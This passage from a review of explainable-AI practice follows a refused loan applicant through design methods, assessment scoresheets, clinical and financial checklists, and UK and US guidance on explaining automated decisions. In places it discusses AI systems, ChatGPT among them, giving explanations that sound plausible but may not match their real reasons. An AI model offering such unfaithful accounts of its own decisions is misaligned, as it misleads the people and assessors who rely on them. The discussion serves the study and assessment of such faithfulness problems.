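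This correction is the best evidence for the process, because a requirement from the interviews exposed a fault that the guide had not prevented. The company kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so neither can be used as evidence. A second team, working on crime analytics, had completed only the first half of the process. Nobody compared either team with one that designed its explanations differently.

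### The refused loan, step by step

Suppose our bank interviews ten refused applicants, including the woman who wanted £10,000. She asks why the bank refused her, what would get her accepted, whether its record of her three loans is up to date, and whether a person could look at her application again. When the interviewer asks why she wants to know, she says she hopes to reapply within six months and suspects a mistake.

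Her first question is a "Why" and her second is a "How to be that". The third doesn't fit any of the nine types well, because the data questions are about the records used to train the model, and hers is about her own file. The fourth is more about the bank's procedures than its model. The process allows new types, so the team can add one for personal records if several other applicants are also worried about mistakes. The team also writes down two requirements: the explanation must suggest something an applicant can do within six months, and it must let her check the facts.

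Following the guide, the team answers "How to be that" with a counterfactual. The first draft says that she would have got the money with one open loan instead of three. This fails the first requirement if she can't pay off two loans in six months. It also fails the second, because it doesn't show which facts about her the model used. For the next draft, the bank looks at whether a higher income would also have got her the money, rules out changes such as being older, and lists the figures in her file. It moves the SHAP values to a second page for anyone who wants more detail on "Why".

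The interviews gave the bank a reason to choose the counterfactual, which had seemed the friendliest explanation from the start, and showed what it left out. They did not show whether the bank's techniques are faithful to the model. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their guide ignores technical subtleties such as the reliability of post-hoc methods. A team could follow all four steps, pick LIME for the Why question and never notice that LIME's answer may vary from run to run, so it would still need something like a fact sheet.

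### A trial with art historians

By May 2023, Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the question bank, and a scoresheet from the AAMAS conference on software agents reuses its question types. But in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found only a few papers that had used it to study users' needs, and none that had tested it on users directly. They watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, a program that searches museum collections for similar images. Each participant spent about 25 minutes searching for images for their own research while thinking aloud. The researchers didn't prompt them to ask for explanations, so any questions arose from using the program. Such questions are better evidence of what users wonder about than designers' recollections are.

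Three researchers matched the transcripts to the question bank and noted needs that it lacked. They ended up with 11 new questions:

- Two are about the interface: what the system can do, and what a particular button or other element does.
- Two are about settings that users can change, and how these affect the results.
- Four are about the output: where an item comes from, what range of items the system can show, how many there are, and why it showed anything before the user had searched.
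- Three are about the system's background: how updates have affected it, whether it learns from this user's actions, and who is responsible for it.

These questions may not all call for an explanation. The IBM researchers had left general usability out of the question bank. Sipos and colleagues reply that users' needs count even if designers don't know how to meet them. That is fair, but a clear label would be enough to tell users what a button does, and knowing that won't help them understand why an AI system behaves as it does. The last question on the list, about who is responsible, is a better candidate for explanation, since a refused applicant in the loan case might well ask it.

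The researchers also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Both are How questions, so the confusion wouldn't affect a team that counts only the broad types, but counts of individual questions mean little if careful readers can't distinguish them. The researchers wrote a definition for every question to help, but had not yet tested the definitions on anyone outside the team. Their participants also came from one profession and used one program.

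### When developers and users want different things

In both the hospital case and the loan case, the users' questions led to techniques that the developers already knew. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) describes a project where clinicians and developers had different ideas of what an explanation was for. Over about a year, the researchers studied the design of a warning system for a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The system estimated the risk that a patient with a certain type of brain haemorrhage would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain, within 48 hours. To explain its estimates, the developers displayed Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP calculates.

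The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its result made sense for the patient. "I am not a mathematician," said one physician, who wanted to see what the staff had done on the day the risk peaked and whether the patient had developed the condition. The developers relied on the data, but the clinicians weighed the model's prediction alongside signs it had no access to, such as a patient losing the use of an arm.

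Third, they differed over new knowledge. The developers hoped that the model would find unknown patterns. The clinicians trusted factors that medical research had already linked to the condition, and became suspicious when the system highlighted others, such as the white blood cell count. One physician recognized that this caution might lead them to miss a discovery, because if the model was right about creatinine, a substance in the blood, they would have found a new warning sign.

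The three differences come from 11 interviews at one hospital about one system. The study reports 112 clinicians and developers, but that total combines the interviews with 95 survey responses and six focus group participants, and it may count some people twice. It lists only four developers. Still, Hekler and Buettner draw a similar contrast from other research, in which physicians cared more about clinical relevance than about technical accounts of the model.

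The clinicians may not have objected to Shapley values themselves. The physician who was no mathematician said the bar chart of fixed factors, such as the severity of the haemorrhage on admission, made sense. The complaint was about a heatmap that tracked laboratory values over time. A simpler display might have solved part of the problem.

Giving the clinicians exactly what they asked for would be risky. Bienefeld and colleagues report that clinicians might trust a clinically plausible result even if they didn't understand how the model had reached it. Lipton described the same danger, that explanations can satisfy people without being true. Clinicians were right to be wary of the model, which was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who would develop the condition and one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. But an explanation that showed only familiar factors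 would have hidden the unusual ones that needed checking. Bienefeld and colleagues recommend helping people both to explore new patterns for research and to check results quickly against established standards when time is short.

The physician in the interviews also asked whether a drug would bring the risk down. This looks like a What if question, but the available techniques could answer it only misleadingly because the model had learned only correlations. Entering a lower creatinine level might reduce the risk score, but treating the patient to lower creatinine would not necessarily reduce the actual risk. The earlier hospital team's list of "risk factors to eliminate" could be misread in the same way. When someone asks What if, a designer therefore has to find out whether the person means the model's score or the actual outcome.

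### Other ways to organise the work

Some companies have their own procedures, such as Google's People + AI Guidebook. Three academic proposals each add something that the question-driven process lacks.

In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) start from the purpose of an explanation and describe how to check whether the explanation achieves it. They reviewed 226 papers and derived eight goals for three groups of people. AI novices might need help to judge how far to trust a system or to see what it does with their data, data experts might need to choose between models, and AI experts might need to debug a model. The researchers pair these goals with five kinds of measure: how well users understand the system, how useful and satisfying they find the explanation, how much they trust the system, how well they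 perform a task with it, and computational tests of the explanation itself.

Seven guidelines put this into practice across three layers: the system's goals, the interface and the algorithm. Teams design in that order and evaluate in reverse. They first check that the explanation is faithful to the model, then that people understand it, and finally that the system meets its goal. This fills the gap in the loan case, because the bank would have to test its explanation method before showing applicants the results. Mohseni and colleagues warn that a fault in the algorithm layer affects the other two and can make later user studies misleading.

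They illustrate the framework with their own project, a news website with an assistant that detects fake stories. By studying how users understood the assistant, the team found that it was usually more confident about fake news than about true news, because the training data was unbalanced. This finding was useful, but the account gives no figures, and no other team tried the guidelines. The pairings also reflect what researchers had chosen to measure, which may not be what works best.

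Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, ask who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. To answer "who", they separate operators, such as bankers and doctors, from subjects, such as customers and patients. The question-driven process focuses on a system's users, and in the hospital case designers consulted doctors and nurses about predictions that concerned patients. A bank that did the same would interview its loan officers but not our applicant. Dhar and colleagues also ask at each stage whom a choice leaves out.

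The framework's only test is an imagined case in which a hospital wants to explain to doctors why a patient is likely to be readmitted, and even there the framework is hard to follow. Its table of methods suggests counterfactuals for operators and puts SHAP among the methods best suited to developers and validators (such as auditors), yet the doctor gets SHAP values. The sample bar chart shows high blood pressure as the third factor, but the accompanying sentence mentions earlier readmissions instead, a mismatch that a trial with even one doctor might have caught.

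*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) studies what people do after reading an explanation, based on interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to decide on drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what information they would use and what they would do with it. The researchers compiled the answers into a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and some outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. Other actions are mental. One doctor, for example, expected to trust the application more.

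A designer can use the catalogue to make testable predictions. Our bank could predict that applicants who see the figures in their file will report any errors, then count how many real errors people report before and after it starts showing them the figures. This is a tougher test than asking whether they liked the explanation. The catalogue itself is based on what 14 people said they would do in an invented situation, with a screen that didn't respond when they clicked. Mansi and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean people affected by a decision, such as the patients and students in their scenarios, but they interviewed only the professionals who would make the decisions.

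## How can the explainability of a whole system be specified and assessed?

A fact sheet describes one explanation method, and a question bank shows which explanations people want. Someone who buys, approves or audits a finished AI system has to judge whether its explanations, taken together, are good enough for its purpose. Banks can use several instruments to make this judgement about a system they already have, or to specify what a new one must be able to explain.

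### IEEE 7001's levels of transparency

The engineers' association IEEE offers its standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, as a free download (IEEE, 2021). "Autonomous" has a wide meaning here. The OECD's catalogue entry mentions care robots and self-driving vehicles, but also medical recommender systems and chatbots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft standard and describe it in *IEEE P7001*, give software that recommends loans as another example.

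The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. It names five groups with different needs: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the published levels for end users roughly as in the middle column below. The right-hand column applies them to our refused loan applicant.

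| Level | What an end user gets | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The decision alone |
| 1 | Information on how the system works in general, including any data it uses | A leaflet on how the bank scores applicants |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online guide to the scoring that she can explore |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases | The reasons for her refusal |
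| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions | A form where she enters one open loan instead of three and sees the new result |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A dialogue that adjusts to what she knows and wants to find out |

Winfield and colleagues set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered and made the higher levels deliberately demanding. In 2021 they considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, and they left level 5 undefined in their table for robots. Designers may skip a level for end users, for example by providing an interactive guide instead of a manual.

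The standard doesn't say which level a system needs. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding that through an ethical risk assessment, and give the example of a fictional company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users. It rejects levels 3 and 4 because the robot does only a few things and can signal them with lights and sounds. For accident investigators it chooses level 3, which requires a log of the robot's main decisions. Winfield and colleagues see value in making the company write down why it does not need the higher levels. Our bank would struggle to justify stopping below level 3, since its system refuses people money.

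But the bank could argue that our applicant is a member of the general public rather than an end user. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, the end users are the clinicians, so the bank's end user would be the loan officer. The levels for the general public mostly require a system to identify itself as a machine and to tell people what data it collects. The applicant could therefore learn that software had scored her and what data it had collected about her, but not why it turned her down.

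### A more detailed scoresheet

Winikoff and colleagues found the existing documents too general to guide anyone who has to build or assess an explanation. The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions about explanations, and an earlier scorecard by Hoffman and colleagues rates each system with a single number from 1 to 7. IEEE 7001 is more detailed, but its medical example requires only an interactive description of the system and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. The example doesn't require anyone to establish where the explanations come from, whether they match the system's real reasons, how confident the system was or how far an explanation applies. It also doesn't require that clinicians be able to ask what would have led to a different recommendation.

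Winikoff and colleagues instead propose a one-page scoresheet that, despite its name, produces no score. Before filling it in, an assessor works out who needs explanations, what they need them for and what could go wrong. An elderly person with a robot at home, for instance, needs to know less about it than the agency that certifies such robots. There is one sheet for everyone, because Hoffman and colleagues had found in interviews that people take the viewpoints of several roles at different times.

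Suppose our bank fills in the sheet for its new letter to refused applicants. The letter gives a counterfactual and the figures on file, with SHAP values on a second page.

| Part of the sheet | What the assessor records | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Access to source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field | Yes to all four, since the bank built the model itself |
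| Veracity | Whether explanations are reliable (low, high or not applicable), and the steps taken to ensure this | High for the counterfactual, because the bank rescores the changed application; unsettled for the SHAP values |
| Global explanations | Information on how the system works and how well | How: yes. How well: no |
| Features of local explanations | Can they be customised? Are they interactive? Do they indicate confidence, and how far they generalise? | No to all four |
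| Concepts | Examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences, values | Features |
| Question types | Did? Why? Why not? Why this rather than that? The same for the future. What if? How to be? How to still be? | Why? and How to be? |
| Automation | Full, partial or manual | Partial: software does the calculations and an employee writes the letter |

The first part covers people as much as files, because source code is more useful to an assessor when the developers can explain it. The guidance suggests noting separately how quickly the developers respond and whether they might hide a weakness.

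Veracity is the scoresheet's name for faithfulness. Winikoff and colleagues have high confidence in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did and considered. If the explanations come from a separate model, someone has to show that this model agrees with the system. The bank's SHAP values fall between these cases. Software calculates them from the bank's own model, but the model doesn't use them to make decisions.

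An extra checklist supports the two boxes for global explanations. To tick "how", the assessor should find a description of the system's structure and process. To tick "how well", they should find its performance, risks and limitations. Further boxes cover the source, size and preparation of any training data. Winikoff and colleagues mention, as one limitation, that a loan system may suit only salaried employees. A self-employed applicant would want to know if this were true of our bank's model.

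The bank learns most from the four missing features. For instance, the letter doesn't warn our applicant that its counterfactual holds only if the rest of her record stays about the same. The bank could easily add a sentence saying so.

The list of concepts suits robots and other software agents better than it suits banks, whose credit models have no beliefs, goals or preferences. One sample explanation covers why software bought someone a bus ticket. The statement "money was available" counts as a belief, getting the person onto the bus is a goal, and choosing the bus because it was quicker than walking shows a preference.

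### Six systems on the scoresheet

Winikoff and colleagues completed the sheet for six very different systems.

| System | What the sheet showed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities to travellers | Answers to many types of question, but no sign of any steps to make its explanations match its real reasons |
| Generative AI that produces medical PET scans | Good general information, but nothing about a particular image except a confidence level |
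| Planner for a service robot | Reliable explanations, which developers must put together by hand from a log |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Reliable and fully automatic answers to a range of questions |
| Teams of robots trained by reinforcement learning | Reliable explanations of what the robots are likely to do, rather than of what they did on one occasion |
| Taxi scheduler that combines learning and planning | Reliable explanations of the planning, put together by hand, and none of the learning |

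ChatGPT was expected to do poorly but could answer a surprising number of question types. A buyer who counted only those types would rank it above the service robot's planner, but the sheet's veracity entries would reverse that order. The best argument for the sheet is that it separates the range of questions a system can answer from the veracity of its answers, which IEEE 7001's levels for end users do not.

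Filling in the sheet took some interpretation. The reinforcement-learning system answers questions of the form "When do the robots do this?", which isn't on the sheet. Winikoff and colleagues decided it was closest to "How to be?", since both ask which conditions lead to a given result. The taxi scheduler has three modules that differ in what they can explain, so Winikoff and colleagues recommend one annotated sheet, or several if the notes become too cluttered. Other assessors might have chosen differently in both cases.

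Winikoff and colleagues conclude that the scoresheet is usable, general and useful, but acknowledge that nobody else has used it. One or more of them had also co-written the papers that introduced three of the six systems (the PET generator, the search-and-rescue simulation and the taxi scheduler), so they knew those systems far better than an outside assessor would. They suggest that a bank could use the sheet to specify a loan system before building it, but they haven't tried this.

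### CLIX-M, a checklist for clinical AI

A checklist for a single sector can include questions about the work people do there. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) is for AI that supports clinical decisions. Its main users are researchers who report on such systems and the editors and reviewers of those reports, so it lists the section of a paper that should cover each item.

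| Item | What researchers should do | Scale or metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | State what the explanations are for | None |
| 2. Domain relevance | Judge whether they are pertinent to the clinical task | Four-point scale; for images, how often they hit a region known to matter |
| 3. Reasonableness, or coherence | Judge whether they agree with clinical reasoning | Four-point scale |
| 4. Actionability | Judge whether a clinician can act on them | Four-point scale |
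| 5. Correctness | Compare them with a known right answer | Share that are correct; for images, overlap or hit rate |
| 6. Confidence | Estimate how certain they are | Confidence intervals from resampled data or retrained models |
| 7. Consistency | Check how much they vary with the design, model or method | Agreement on features, rank correlation |
| 8. Robustness | Describe how any combination of explanation methods works | None |
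| 9. Causal validity | Discuss whether they capture causes | Error or rank correlation against known causes |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | Relate them to the course of the patient's illness | None |
| 11. Bias and fairness | Report what they reveal about unfair treatment | Fairness metrics such as equalised odds |
| 12. Troubleshooting | Compare the main factors behind right and wrong predictions | Frequencies, means and standard deviations |
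| 13. Interpretation | Interpret the findings as a whole | None |
| 14. Limitations | Discuss what the explanations cannot do | None |

Brankovic and colleagues based the checklist on recent literature and the Australian e-Health Research Centre's earlier interview-style study with clinicians on ethical risks in clinical AI. They cite the study for the claims that clinicians trust explanations more when they match the clinicians' own reasoning and include a measure of confidence. They don't say how many clinicians took part, and they leave the methods to a separate report.

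Clinicians also supply the ratings for items 2 to 4. They might rate an explanation anywhere from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", using Grice's maxims as a guide. Brankovic and colleagues recommend asking several experts, because experts can reason differently, and advise against adding up the three ratings. They set no pass mark, since the right threshold depends on the use.

Their example for actionability is the time a patient has spent in hospital. A long stay is associated with a higher risk of getting worse, but no clinician can undo it. They therefore advise showing only highly relevant, actionable factors on the main screen and treating others as optional context. This saves time in intensive care, but it can hide what the model relied on. If the length of the stay was the main reason for an alert, a doctor who sees only blood pressure and oxygen will misunderstand why it went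 off.

The checklist also has no item that directly assesses faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model did. Item 5 sounds similar, but it compares explanations with the clinical truth. Lago and colleagues' flawed classifier relies on the background of the image, so a heatmap that accurately highlighted the background would fail on correctness, while one that wrongly highlighted the diseased tissue would pass.

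Brankovic and colleagues acknowledge other conflicts. An explanation can seem actionable without being causally valid, a medically relevant factor can be unfair to use, and details about uncertainty can overload a busy clinician. They call the checklist provisional. Their next step is a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they broadly agree. They expect trials at several institutions to follow as the checklist spreads. Trials with working clinicians would be needed to show that explanations with better ratings lead to better care, since the Delphi process can show only that experts like the items.

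### What researchers have done with CLIX-M

*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues, 2026) supports its own study with a section that maps it to the CLIX-M checklist. The researchers used records of 1,415 emergency visits by people with diabetes at 11 Spanish hospitals, and trained models to tell whether a patient's blood sugar was dangerously low or high. They explained the results with SHAP and other methods.

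The mapping to CLIX-M is loose. They say they meet its principle of "simulatability" and its requirement for "reproducibility", but neither is among the checklist's 14 items. They report that practising clinicians reviewed the model's decision paths, but their account of the review includes no ratings on the checklist's scales. They also conclude that the patterns reflect real clinical mechanisms rather than coincidence. Brankovic and colleagues warn against this inference under item 9, because SHAP shows correlations and doesn't establish causes.

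The predictions were weak. The models were right 70–74% of the time, but even the best did no better than a program that always answered "low blood sugar". Such a program would have been right 74% of the time in the first analysis, where 897 of 1,215 patients had low blood sugar, and 70% of the time in the second. Rotbei and colleagues acknowledge that they made no comparison with such simple rules. CLIX-M does not require one, because it covers explanations and leaves predictive performance to other reporting guidelines. Rotbei and colleagues could therefore claim to follow a checklist for explanations even though the predictions being explained had little value. They say that their method still needs a prospective test with clinicians.

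Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, propose building the CLIX-M checklist into software. In their design, a language model rewrites the raw output of an explanation method for doctors, and the system scores the result for faithfulness, completeness, actionability and clarity. Low-scoring explanations go to a human expert. They adapted these criteria from CLIX-M, though only actionability has the same name there. The design has not been built, and in it software would give the ratings that clinicians give under CLIX-M. Barki and colleagues say that CLIX-M needs prospective validation, meaning tests on new cases in real clinical settings, before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard.

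### Checklists for Dutch banks and insurers

In a company, a good question may go unanswered because nobody is in charge of it. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving each of its 18 checkpoints a stage of development, a responsible person who makes the decision, and an accountable person who approves it. Each checkpoint has one or more questions, and Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI* puts all of this into a compact table. The selection below adds questions our bank might ask.

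| Checkpoint | Stage | Responsible | Accountable | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of explainability | Business and data understanding | Business analyst, model developer | Model owner | Must every refusal come with reasons? |
| Type of AI model | Model development | Model developer | Model owner | Would a simple scorecard be accurate enough? |
| People's need for explanations | Model development | Model developer | Model owner | What do refused applicants ask? |
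| What to explain to whom | Model development | Business analyst | Product owner | Should applicants see what loan officers see? |
| How to deliver the explanation | Model development | Model developer | Model owner, product owner | A letter or a phone call? |
| How to evaluate the explanations | Model operations | Model validator | Product owner | Do applicants understand the letter? |

Two of the 18 checkpoints apply to the whole organisation, including one on its principles for explainability. Of the rest, four belong to the first stage, eleven to model development and one to operations. A bank that followed the table literally would not ask what people need until development had begun, would leave that question to the model's developer, and would evaluate the explanations only once the system was running. However, Van den Berg and colleagues advise teams to discuss every checkpoint at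 the start and return to some of them later, and they expect companies to adapt the roles.

Van den Berg and colleagues based their checklist on the literature and on 15 interviews at two firms, the bank De Volksbank and the business lender Floryn, then revised it after discussing it with 19 people in two focus groups. At Floryn, a model predicts whether underwriters will accept or reject an application, which lets the firm process about 70% of requests instantly. Sales officers see the SHAP values during calls with applicants. Since the model predicts what an underwriter would do, those values explain the underwriters' habits at least as much as the applicant's finances. The most urgent problem the team found was that data scientists could identify the important factors but had trouble communicating them, even to colleagues.

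The forerunner of this checklist, *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Insurance Domain* (Koster, Kosman and Visser, 2021), adds 11 checks to an existing list from SIVI, the Dutch insurance industry's standards institute. Koster and colleagues held four interviews to learn how insurers and their suppliers used AI, and four more to refine the draft, but did not consult any consumers. All but one of the checks call for an open answer. The checks include how consumers can get more information or complain, which would cover our applicant's wish to have a person look at her case again.

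### What a ticked box records

The papers proposing these instruments mostly describe them with confidence. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes levels that can be "assessed objectively". Van den Berg and colleagues want to ensure "proper and meaningful explanations" for everyone concerned, and Koster and colleagues suggest that a completed checklist could reassure business partners and clients. Brankovic and colleagues more modestly call CLIX-M a first step. The evidence in these papers consists of worked examples, some fictional, and interviews and discussions about drafts. None of the papers tests whether two assessors would fill in the same form alike, or whether using the form improves how a system explains itself.

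IEEE 7001 is objective because its test is simple. Under the draft, an assessor decides only whether a system demonstrably has the feature that a level requires. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so our bank could comply by publishing a leaflet, without ever telling anyone why it refused them. Winfield and colleagues foresaw this problem, and they consider it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant". They want the levels reported for each group.

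Checking only whether an explanation feature is present can mislead assessors at the higher levels too. The draft defines transparency as honest information, which should rule out invented reasons. But an assessor who looked only for a "why?" function would find one in ChatGPT, whether or not its answers were true. Assessors could also easily miss differences in quality. If one bank explained a refusal in plain English and another gave the same facts in statistical jargon, their scoresheets could have identical ticks for question types, concepts and automation.

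Van den Berg and colleagues advise teams to use the checkpoints in their checklist as headings in a system's documentation, and to write down each decision and the reasons for it rather than tick items off. Readers can challenge a poor written answer more easily than a tick.

An assessor can also test the system instead of taking the developer's word. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two cases that the system treats differently even though its explanation mentions only features they share. Suppose the bank's letter gave our applicant's income of £28,000 as the only reason for refusing her. The assessor could resubmit her application with one open loan instead of three and everything else unchanged. The model would accept this application even though the income is the same, so the letter must have left out a factor that affected the decision.

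## What do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

Official documents on explaining AI range from binding articles of the EU's AI Act to voluntary advice, and the most detailed ones are mostly voluntary. The fullest practical advice is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for data science and AI, The Alan Turing Institute. In *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*, Hackston (2021) explains that they published it in May 2020 because the economic benefits of AI depend on people trusting organisations to use their information fairly.

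### Four principles and six types of explanation

The guidance rests on four principles, which the ICO's *The principles to follow* sets out.

- Be transparent. Tell people about an AI-assisted decision before making it, then give them a "truthful and meaningful explanation" at the right time.
- Be accountable. Put someone in charge of explainability, give people a human contact, and keep proof that they received explanations.
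- Consider context. Choose the model and the explanation to suit the setting, the person and what is at stake.
- Reflect on impacts. Think about the effects on individuals and on society from the start of the project, and record any new ones.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides explanations into six types to make these general statements usable. Each type has a process side, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome side, which deals with a single decision. The last two columns of the table below apply the types to our refused loan applicant.

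| Type | What it covers | About her refusal | About the bank's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why | Her open loans lowered the score most, then her income | Why the bank chose a model it can explain |
| Responsibility | Who | Whom to contact for a human review, and how long it takes | Who answers for each stage, from design to the letter |
| Data | What information | The income, loans and job history on file, and their sources | Where the training records came from and how the bank checked them |
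| Fairness | Whether the treatment was equitable | Whether similar applicants got the same result | How the bank looked for bias |
| Safety and performance | How well the system works | How reliable scores are for people like her | How the bank tests the model |
| Impact | What effects it has | What the refusal means for her | How the bank monitors the effects of its refusals |

An organisation need not supply all six explanations, but the range is useful because it covers two of our applicant's questions that had no good place in the IBM question bank. The data explanation covers whether the bank's record of her loans was up to date, and the responsibility explanation covers whether a person could look again at the decision. These questions probably fit here because a data protection regulator starts from a person's right to challenge a decision rather than from a list of explanation techniques.

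The ICO and the Turing want a rationale explanation to show how the organisation's reasoning takes account of the individual's specific circumstances, background and personal qualities. This requirement is hard to satisfy honestly. A credit model with three inputs, for example, takes account of only three circumstances. Our applicant may have taken out her newest loan to pay for a training course, but the model has no input for that, so the truthful explanation is that her reasons for borrowing made no difference.

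### From choosing a type to delivering it

*Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, is the part of their guidance meant for technical teams. It sets out six tasks, applied below to the loan case.

1. Select the priority explanations. The bank looks at its sector, the use of the system and the effect on applicants. The guidance suggests that rationale and responsibility will usually come first. Refused applicants also worry about mistakes, so the bank adds data.
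2. Collect and prepare the data with explanation in mind. The bank records where each figure comes from and avoids inputs that nobody could explain to a customer.
3. Build the system so that the team can extract the information. This is where the bank decides between a scorecard and a complex model with a tool such as SHAP on top.
4. Translate the model's rationale into reasons people can understand. "Open loans: −0.15" becomes a sentence about her three loans.
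5. Prepare the staff who will use the system. Loan officers learn what the score means and when to doubt it.
6. Build and present the explanation. The bank puts the main reasons in the letter and the rest behind a link or on a second page.

The tasks come with checklists of statements for a team to confirm. For the first task, the team confirms that it has prioritized rationale and responsibility explanations and considered the setting and possible impacts. These statements are good reminders of what to discuss but weak tests, because a team can truthfully confirm that it considered the impact on applicants and then send them a letter they can't understand.

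In its summary of the consultation on the draft, the ICO (2020) reported that 34 of 39 respondents found the principles helpful and 30 of 39 found the explanation types clear. The sample was small and self-selected, and respondents could find a principle helpful without knowing whether they had satisfied it.

### British law at the end of 2026

The 2020 guidance has no legal force of its own. The ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice and "not a statutory code". Parts of it are also out of date because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the underlying law. The guidance is under review, according to a notice on the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*.

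The UK's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). They cover decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The old law prohibited most such decisions and listed exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO summarises the change as giving people "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation must give people information about the decision and let them give their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

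The ICO published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026. In its documents, "must" marks a legal requirement, while "should" marks what the regulator expects an organisation to do in order to comply well. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) (ADM means automated decision-making) uses both words for explanations:

- The organisation must explain how it reached this particular decision and what the impact is, give a concise rationale, and make clear how to challenge the result. Repeating the general privacy notice is not enough.
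- It should name the factors that contributed, state whether it used profiling, and disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result.
- It should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points.

The draft includes a loan example, in which a person might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Our bank's letter includes the figures on file but omits the period they cover and how to contest the refusal. The bank could easily add both. The counterfactual is the most useful line in the letter, but it is on neither list, so the bank could drop it and still follow the draft.

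The bank must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex. Other duties are less precise and depend on judgement, as does whether the rules apply at all. If a loan officer reviews each refusal before it goes out, and has the training and authority to change it, the decision is no longer solely automated and the safeguards no longer apply. The 2020 guidance still covers that case, and advises the bank to explain how the officer used the score. Adding a human reviewer therefore largely replaces the bank's legal duty to explain the individual decision with a recommendation, though the general duty of transparency remains.

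A third document, a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, will carry more weight than either of these. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to write it. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Fines under the existing rules can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

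The timetable for both the code and the guidance has slipped. In the spring Leiu expected the code in 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter expected it to take effect in 2027. Arnold & Porter also expected the final guidance on automated decisions that summer, while the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists its plans, gave "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". By then a new Information Commission was replacing the ICO, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) noted. A British bank therefore has a binding law, a draft that interprets it and older advice under review, but no code.

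### NIST's four principles

When NIST, the US standards agency, consulted on its own principles, David Leslie of the Turing sent in *Explaining decisions made with AI* as an attachment to his comments. NIST's final document of September 2021 is much shorter and more abstract. It gives four principles for an explainable system:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
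- Meaningful: the people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST deliberately made its explanation principle easy to satisfy. A system only has to give a reason, and the next two principles cover whether that reason is intelligible and true. This division is clearer than the ICO's "truthful and meaningful" because it shows developers that the two qualities need separate tests and may conflict. For example, a printout of every calculation in our bank's model would be accurate but not meaningful to the applicant.

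The fourth principle covers when a system should withhold an answer. In NIST's example, a system that identifies birds is shown a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. Our bank's model should likewise refer an applicant to a human if she is unlike anyone in its training data. NIST left others to decide how unlike she must be, or how confident the model must be before it may answer. It also acknowledged in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy.

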